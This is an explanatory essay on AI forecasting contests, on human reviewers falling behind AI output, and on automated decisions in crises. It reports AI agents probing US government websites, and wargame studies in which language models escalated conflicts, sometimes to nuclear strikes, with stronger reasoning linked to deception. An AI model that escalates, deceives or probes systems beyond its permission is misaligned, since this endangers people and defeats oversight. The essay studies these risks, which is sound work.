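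One question in a 2026 contest, for example, was whether the hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius would affect at least five people who were not passengers. A system built like Cassi's might look up how many crew and medical staff had been near the patients, how often the virus passes between people, and whether any laboratory had confirmed a case ashore. If one model then estimated 10% and another 30%, the final model could examine why they differed instead of averaging the two figures. However, combining forecasts does not correct an error when both models have relied on the same mistaken news report.

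Developers can also test a model repeatedly on a past event, which they can't do with people. They give the model only the information that was available before the event, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened, adjust the instructions and try again. The test is fair only if the model has no later information, and a language model may have read about the event in training.

AI systems' main advantage over people is how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster working with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author thinks life experience matters less in forecasting than he once believed, because people often use judgement only where full research would take too long. He also reports that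 the systems can't open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning or misapply probability, and miss connections that a person would make.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events.

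In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked Cassi's system first among the AI entries. The difference in accuracy between that system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The differences for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were not significant either (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which the institute said no AI model had done before.

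Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute was fairly careful about this, calling the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal, *Not So Fast*, the same month. Its main complaint is that the human scores date from July 2024. The AI systems have improved since then, but the human side of the comparison is one set of forecasts from people working mostly alone. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and update their answers, and Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also thinks that many of the market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

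Good Judgment's other serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, meaning the probability on the site the question came from. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model could do quite well by repeating the price it was given. Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters correctly held at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s, though a forecaster at 90% would have scored only 0.01 worse on the Brier score.

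The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded much of the complaint about old data. In July it warned that its comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that would become less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects the results of that round to become outdated too, and wants a continuous contest in which people can update their forecasts.

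The institute addresses the copying of market prices mainly through its scoring. It subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's, using the price on the day forecasts are due, so a forecaster can rank above the market only by beating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once he corrected for running so many tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, with squared errors lower than the market's by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively. The difference between the two is too small to show which is better, especially as they answered different questions. The human forecasters had also seen the market prices, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

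Copying the market price is therefore a poor explanation for the results at the top of the table, but it explains a lot about those further down. Dominus compared the scores of the benchmark's own models with and without the price, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With the price they scored 68.1, slightly worse than if they had repeated it. Without it they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by answering 50% every time. The specialised systems are surely better than that, but nobody has run the same paired test on them. That test would be more useful for catastrophic risks, because there may well be no market price for an event such as an unexplained pneumonia in one Siberian town.

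### The Metaculus contests

Unlike ForecastBench, the forecasting site Metaculus has fresh human competitors. People and AI systems can both enter its seasonal Metaculus Cup, where they answer about fifty questions over four months. They gain points for staying close to the right answer for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's system came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

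Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, made the winning bot. He told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that the expensive methods add little, that luck matters a good deal over fifty questions, or probably both. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best.

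A bot's ranking depends heavily on whom it is compared with. A simpler bot that used a single Claude model placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but many people answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot also placed 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, a below-average result.

A second contest, FutureEval, is better designed for comparing the best people with the best machines. Metaculus compares the combined answers of ten professional forecasters it has picked with those of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 their score had risen to −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

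*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question (*p* = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. In July, Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in this contest as evidence against parity, but that lead has nearly disappeared. The February projection by Metaculus (2026) that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027 no longer looks rash.

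The best individual professionals may still be ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots for a team also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Even if AI forecasts were only as accurate as human ones, institutions could afford more of them. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, a health agency that wanted forecasts for a hundred disease clusters would pay about a million dollars for human forecasts or a few hundred for AI forecasts, which it could also afford to update every day. For questions like these, which resolve within weeks and let an agency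 check the accuracy of its forecasts, the case for using AI is already strong, provided that agencies don't all rely on the same system.

### Why a good record says little about extinction

Suppose that the true chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 3%, and a forecaster answers 0.38%. By the formula above, her mistake adds (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to her expected Brier score. Chance adds 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, roughly forty times as much. Worse, there is a 97% chance that extinction does not happen, in which case her answer would get a better score than the correct one.

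The two answers are very different for anyone planning a budget, though. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million.

Scores cannot separate the two answers, because that would require many similar events, and there is no set of resolved extinction forecasts to average over. With independent events that each had a true probability of 3%, it would take nearly 700 of them for the expected difference in average score to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling skill from luck. The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and would reduce the number to about 390.

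So researchers have to look for skill on other questions and hope that it carries over. People who did well on the tournament's 38 resolved questions did not agree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of every long-term risk it examined. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. The success of the "no change" rule is also a reason for caution, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing terrible will happen can have an excellent record until a catastrophe occurs.

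Participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI was only 0.088%. Hadshar is rightly cautious about treating these scores as a guide to accuracy, because the superforecasters did better mainly by predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they could know each other's opinions well without being better at forecasting the risks themselves.

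Another approach is to look for earlier events that would show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which people worried about AI, whose median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, worked with sceptics, whose median was 0.12%. They looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one, so waiting until 2030 would apparently settle little, at least for the people in that study.

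Very small probabilities are also hard to state consistently. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that when the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. A researcher at the institute replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

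AI systems face all the same problems as human forecasters but will still give an answer. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a live demonstration in which he and a Metaculus employee asked its Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Such a tool can present a probability for this in the same format as a forecast of next month's oil price, but only the oil forecast is supported by a track record.

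AI systems' record in forecasting AI progress also gives reason for doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a survey of open problems by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One explanation is that good forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before and then adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that keeps breaking with its past. A more charitable one is that advances in AI tend to come together, so a string of misses amounts to one large mistake. Nobody can yet tell which is right. Telling an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't help much, according to researchers at the institute, because it raises all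 its estimates without working out what that would lead to.

Governments use five- and ten-year forecasts for planning. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told reporters that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI in forecasts of this length. Good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A minister deciding whether to close the border during an outbreak needs estimates of how many people will die if she closes it and how many if she doesn't. Forecasters call these conditional forecasts. Prediction markets rarely offer them, partly because the organisers have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met.

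AI companies offer conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence that these are accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The forecasting researchers Scott Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Cassi disagrees, and *Open Thread 461* notes that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. However, a company's confidence in its own product is weak evidence. The institute is preparing a proper test.

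Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister who is deciding whether to close a border. Suppose that half of all outbreaks are severe, and that governments close their borders in 80% of severe outbreaks but only 20% of mild ones. Suppose also that closing the border cuts the chance of heavy losses from 80% to 60% in severe outbreaks and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Most outbreaks with closed borders are severe, so the chance of heavy losses is 50% where the border is closed and 32% where it is open. A forecast giving those two figures would be accurate, but a minister who relied on it would keep the border open and so increase the chance of heavy losses.

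The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices in the same outbreak. In this example, the chance of heavy losses would be 35% if the border were closed in every outbreak and 50% if it were never closed. To get these figures, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of heavy losses for each combination of outbreak severity and border policy, and then average the estimates for each policy according to how common severe outbreaks are.

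This is easy with one complicating factor, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No team of people would work through them all, but an AI system could do so fairly cheaply. This may be the most valuable thing AI forecasters can offer people who manage risks. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. More computing also can't correct for a factor the forecaster leaves out. If that factor affects both the decision and the outcome, the answer can still be wrong in the same way as before.

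Causal forecasts are difficult to check because history runs only once. If a minister closes the border, nobody sees what would have happened had it stayed open. The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what difference the decision made. They can then compare how well an AI system answers ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between the three kinds of question should be different in the real world. That may be too hopeful for catastrophes, because an AI system can learn a game's fixed rules, but nobody fully knows how a new pathogen will behave.

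## Why human capacity to evaluate is under strain

A health agency that pays a few dollars for each AI forecast can buy more forecasts than its staff can read. AI systems also write laboratory reports, computer code and emergency plans, which people have to check too. Many people now argue that the human ability to evaluate AI output can't keep up. They may mean that there is too much to check, too little time, or that the work is too hard for the people checking it. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers helps with a backlog, but not with a plan that none of the reviewers understands.

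### Too much to check

Suppose an agency's reviewers can read 120 reports a week and only 100 arrive. Then the people who write the reports start using AI, and the number arriving each week doubles every four months. It reaches 100 × 2^(*t*/4) after *t* months, so the reviewers start to fall behind in about one month. After a year, 800 reports arrive each week and the reviewers can read 15% of them. By then about 11,000 reports are unread, which is nearly two years' work. Doubling the staff at the start, or halving the reading time with a tool, would have delayed the backlog by only four months.

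Some of the best real measurements come from software. Programmers submit changes to a product as "pull requests", and a colleague normally reviews each one before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of that increase. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is about 1.5 times.

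The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, doubling roughly every eight months. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at first but only 68% by the end, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. As human review declined, AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

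Merge rates and the rate of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate, which drifted from 91% to 85%, is weak evidence about quality because reviewing had itself become more lenient or automatic. Reverts are better evidence, since developers should have to undo more changes if more bad code gets through. The revert rate did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But developers only revert changes when they notice a fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The AI reviewers may have been as good as the people they replaced, the people may never have caught much, or faults may be accumulating unnoticed. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and it covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

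Public code shows a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared early 2024 with the months up to June 2026 in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the old rate where the researchers could detect AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. The rate would have fallen to about 35% if reviewers had written the same number of comments on 183% more code, so they may be working as hard as ever with their attention spread more thinly. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes by ordinary contributors that showed no sign of AI. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

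Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Too little time

A reviewer may have to decide before she has finished reading a report, even if it is the only one she has. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological change into less than ten years, and that human decision-making would not speed up to match.

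Their argument starts from growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of a given quality falls about tenfold. Together, these increase the amount of work AI systems can do about 25-fold a year. At these rates, once AI systems did as much research as people, total effort would go from two units, one human and one AI, to about 26 within a year.

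This argument assumes that the trends will continue until AI research matches human research, and that the extra effort will produce new technology at something like the same rate. Either assumption could be wrong. Thirteen times the effort won't yield thirteen times the discoveries if researchers are waiting for clinical trials or a particle accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than drug development. Their conclusion requires only a tenfold speed-up overall, which leaves some room for such delays.

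"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speed-up by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, his brother and adviser, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". The effect would be the same if technology changed at its historical pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

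The comparison works better as an illustration than as a forecast. Faster research would not make a Soviet ship cross the Atlantic any sooner, and the leaders on the other side would need time to think too. Instead, crises would probably come closer together and more often involve weapons nobody had studied. The compressed timeline has more than one nuclear close call a year, which leaves little time to learn from the last one. Extra staff help less with this than with a backlog, because twenty advisers can't think through one ultimatum twenty times as fast as one can.

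Institutions could save some time by changing their rules, but a government can do much less about how long a minister takes to understand something new. In 2020 US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. A government can shorten a notice period, though outsiders would then have less time to prepare objections.

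### Too hard to judge

An author who checks her own work removes the mistakes she can see. If she is much more skilled than the person judging it, he will also miss most of the mistakes that remain. Giving him more time or adding judges of the same ability won't help much. He may rely instead on signs such as clear writing and a confident tone, but AI systems can produce those whether or not the reasoning is sound.

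Suppose one emergency plan in ten has a fatal flaw, and reviewers never reject a sound plan. If they catch 90% of the flawed plans, about 1% of the plans they approve are flawed. If the plans are too difficult for them to evaluate well and they catch only 20%, about 8% of the approved plans are flawed, which is hardly better than the 10% they would get by approving everything. The approval itself doesn't show how reliable the review was.

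Even skilled people can do badly on graduate-level science questions outside their own field. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that experts with or studying for doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65% on a set of such questions in late 2023, when the best AI model scored 39%. Within roughly another year, the leading models had overtaken the experts. The makers of the test also gave it to skilled people from other fields, who averaged 34%, where guessing would have earned 25%. They had access to the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Someone who can't tell which of four answers is right will struggle to judge whether an AI has picked the right one, although a good explanation might help.

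People can sometimes judge a result without following the reasoning behind it. A patient with no medical training can tell that a fever has gone. This is less useful for catastrophic risks, because the result may come too late to correct anything. AI systems have also tended to outperform experts first on short questions with clear answers, which are often the easiest to check. Human evaluators probably need the most help with long plans whose success depends on many uncertain facts.

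### The person the law relies on

Many rules for AI assume that a competent person is checking. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. High-risk systems include those with certain listed uses, such as running critical infrastructure, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

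Companies do not have to comply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military or national-security purposes, so it won't govern AI in nuclear command.

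Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 is vague about how well an overseer must understand the system. It also sets no general limit on how many cases one person may oversee. Even if a company designs a system with clear explanations and a working stop button, its customer could give one employee four hundred cases a day to oversee. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. For most uses of these systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

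Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that such oversight is bound to become nominal, because the law holds people responsible, people can examine only so much in a day, and competition pushes companies to produce more than that. He wants regulators to cap the number of cases a supervisor handles each day and ban batch approval. The argument is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Naito's claim that assistive tools can't raise the limit, because people would then have to check the tools, seems too strong. Testing a tool on a few hundred past cases can take far less work than rereading everything it handles, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

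A supervisor in this position may also take the blame for decisions she could not control. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

A partial example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch, for hours at a time, a car that almost never needed her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of work.

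In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on the machine. A legal duty can therefore make a supervisor use her time better without giving her more time.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Most people need several minutes with a pencil to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Much useful work is also easier to check than to do, so a person can sometimes confirm an answer she could never have found. This weakens the argument that people can't evaluate work that is too difficult for them to do, and it means a few reviewers can keep up with many writers.

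A reviewer who can check work faster than a writer produces it will still fall behind if the writer's output grows for long enough. If that output doubled every four months, a reviewer who could check ten times the initial amount would fall behind after about 13 months. Some work is also no easier to check than to produce. An inspector can reject a laboratory's safety plan after finding one way for a pathogen to escape, but to approve it responsibly she has to rule out every likely one, which may be harder than writing the plan was.

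Software seems to fall in between. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written requests did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay may be due more to a shortage of reviewers' time than to bad code.

### Reading a sample

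Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Like tax authorities, which audit a small share of returns, independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. They might call a ninety-minute meeting at short notice, and the researchers could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to halt any release that depended on it until somebody could.

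The chance of finding at least one failure grows with each random audit, just as a small yearly risk builds up over a century. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. These numbers barely depend on the total amount of work, so sampling is a good answer to the argument from volume when carelessness is widespread.

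Random auditing is a poor safeguard when a single failure could be catastrophic. If one piece of work in a thousand would fail, auditors would need about 4,600 random audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If an agency's reviewers read a random 120 of their 800 weekly reports, they would have a 15% chance of reading the one that described a new pathogen. Starting with suspicious-looking reports would improve their chances if the dangerous one looked suspicious.

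Comprehension audits are also untested, and they measure whether researchers understand their work, not whether the work is right. Auditors would need to be experts themselves, so the method can't be used on work that no available expert understands.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to automate checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results from an unreleased model. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

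A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. Someone still has to check that these mean what they should. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove the conjecture. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

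In September OpenAI published a separate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that its Lean proof does not match the written paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

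Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one because it contained a sign error and the other two because they depended on it, and revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but nobody can know the true error rate until people have checked the rest.

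Checking the results will take a while. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, and he worries most about those without Lean proofs. Even a correct proof may be of little use if readers can't understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

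A Lean proof still saves experts a great deal of labour, because they can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement instead of checking every line of a long argument. The share of results with such proofs may also rise, because producing them has become quick. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models proved a conjecture about waves on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day.

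Few decisions about catastrophic risks are mathematical in this way, though. A programmer might prove that a laboratory's control software never opens both airlock doors at once, but no proof can show that the door seals are intact or that a quarantine is long enough for an unidentified disease.

### Choosing a slower pace

The agency's reviewers fell behind because reports doubled every four months, and people can change that rate. If reports took two years to double, the reviewers would keep up for about six months instead of one, and after a year they could still read 85% of reports. Slower growth only delays the problem unless the agency also trains more reviewers or caps the number of reports it accepts.

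In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Bodkin and colleagues report that other researchers want limits on the computing power companies use to improve AI capabilities, and a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model in its own AI research.

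Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei, and both companies promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither promised to test whether its staff understand what they are building. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. None of these commitments limits how fast the companies develop AI. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month, but it did so because its agents had probed US government websites, not as part of an agreement to slow down.

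The main objection to slowing down is competition. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff, and a less careful rival may reach the same point first. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to weaken audits too, and think the best protection would be an outside mandate that binds all the competing companies.

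This objection is strong against one company slowing down alone but weaker against a joint slowdown, which the heads of two leading rivals say they want. The companies and governments would need a way to confirm that each company was keeping to it. A joint slowdown would also delay AI systems that could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up vaccine design.

Companies can also pace what they release without slowing their research. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Holding back the others until more of them had Lean proofs would probably have done OpenAI little harm, and mathematicians would have had fewer than half as many results to deal with at once. A health agency could similarly limit the number of AI-written plans it accepts each week to what its staff can read, as long as it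 had a separate, faster route for apparent emergencies.

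## AI systems acting without a human decision

Some dangers develop too quickly even for emergency procedures that rely on a person, so engineers automated the responses to many of them decades ago. A nuclear reactor, for example, shuts itself down when its instruments detect a dangerous rise in power, without waiting for an operator. Most such systems follow fixed rules and aren't AI in the modern sense, but they provide the longest record of what happens when machines act without prior human approval.

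### When there are minutes or seconds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more launches and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He could not launch anything himself, but the missiles would arrive within about half an hour, leaving his superiors little time to check his report. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

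On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The only air traffic controller at work in Zurich was covering two workstations during maintenance on his equipment, and he noticed the danger late. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS. The Russian crew disagreed briefly and then followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had told them. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS first told the Russian crew to climb, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

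The Petrov and Überlingen cases are poor evidence for whether a person or a machine should have the last word. People remember them because of how they ended, so they don't show how often either rule works. TCAS instructions are also safe only when both crews follow them. The Überlingen collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If the cargo crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Russian jet would probably have passed below them. Regulators later made it clear that crews must follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees.

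The harm from a mistake was very different in the two cases. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the harm from failing to act on a real danger, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*). A needless climb wastes some fuel and frightens people on board. If that is a ten-thousandth as bad as a collision, a crew should climb whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.01%. For a nuclear launch, *F* is a war that would kill many millions of people. *M* is smaller than it seems, because retaliating would not save the people under the incoming missiles, and Soviet submarines could have retaliated later anyway. If *F* were nine times *M*, the Soviet leaders would have needed to be more than 90% sure that an attack was real before launching.

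They also had no good way to estimate *p*. Engineers can test TCAS against thousands of recorded and simulated encounters, but nobody had observed the satellite system during a real attack. Petrov had evidence that the system did not use, such as the lack of any radar detection, whereas the controller in Zurich had less current information than TCAS and told the Russian crew to look for the other plane in the wrong direction.

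Automatic action therefore makes most sense when its error rate is known, its mistakes do little harm and people have too little time to contribute. For some decisions, only the last condition holds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system wrongly classified both as missiles. People were nominally in charge each time, but a person with a few seconds and no other source of information can do little except agree with the system.

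### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Choosing how to respond to a rival's threat requires broader judgement than avoiding a collision, and until recently no machine could try it. Language models can now attempt it, and researchers have tested them in wargames, which are simulated conflicts like those armed forces use for training.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first of these experiments. Eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, on each of 14 simulated days. The team tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in all. Every model escalated at first and none clearly de-escalated later, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude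 2 never took a nuclear action. In the game that began peacefully, GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear action per run, or 0.21% of the hundreds of actions its eight nations took. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the experiment included 14,400 simulations, and that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour and deception more likely.

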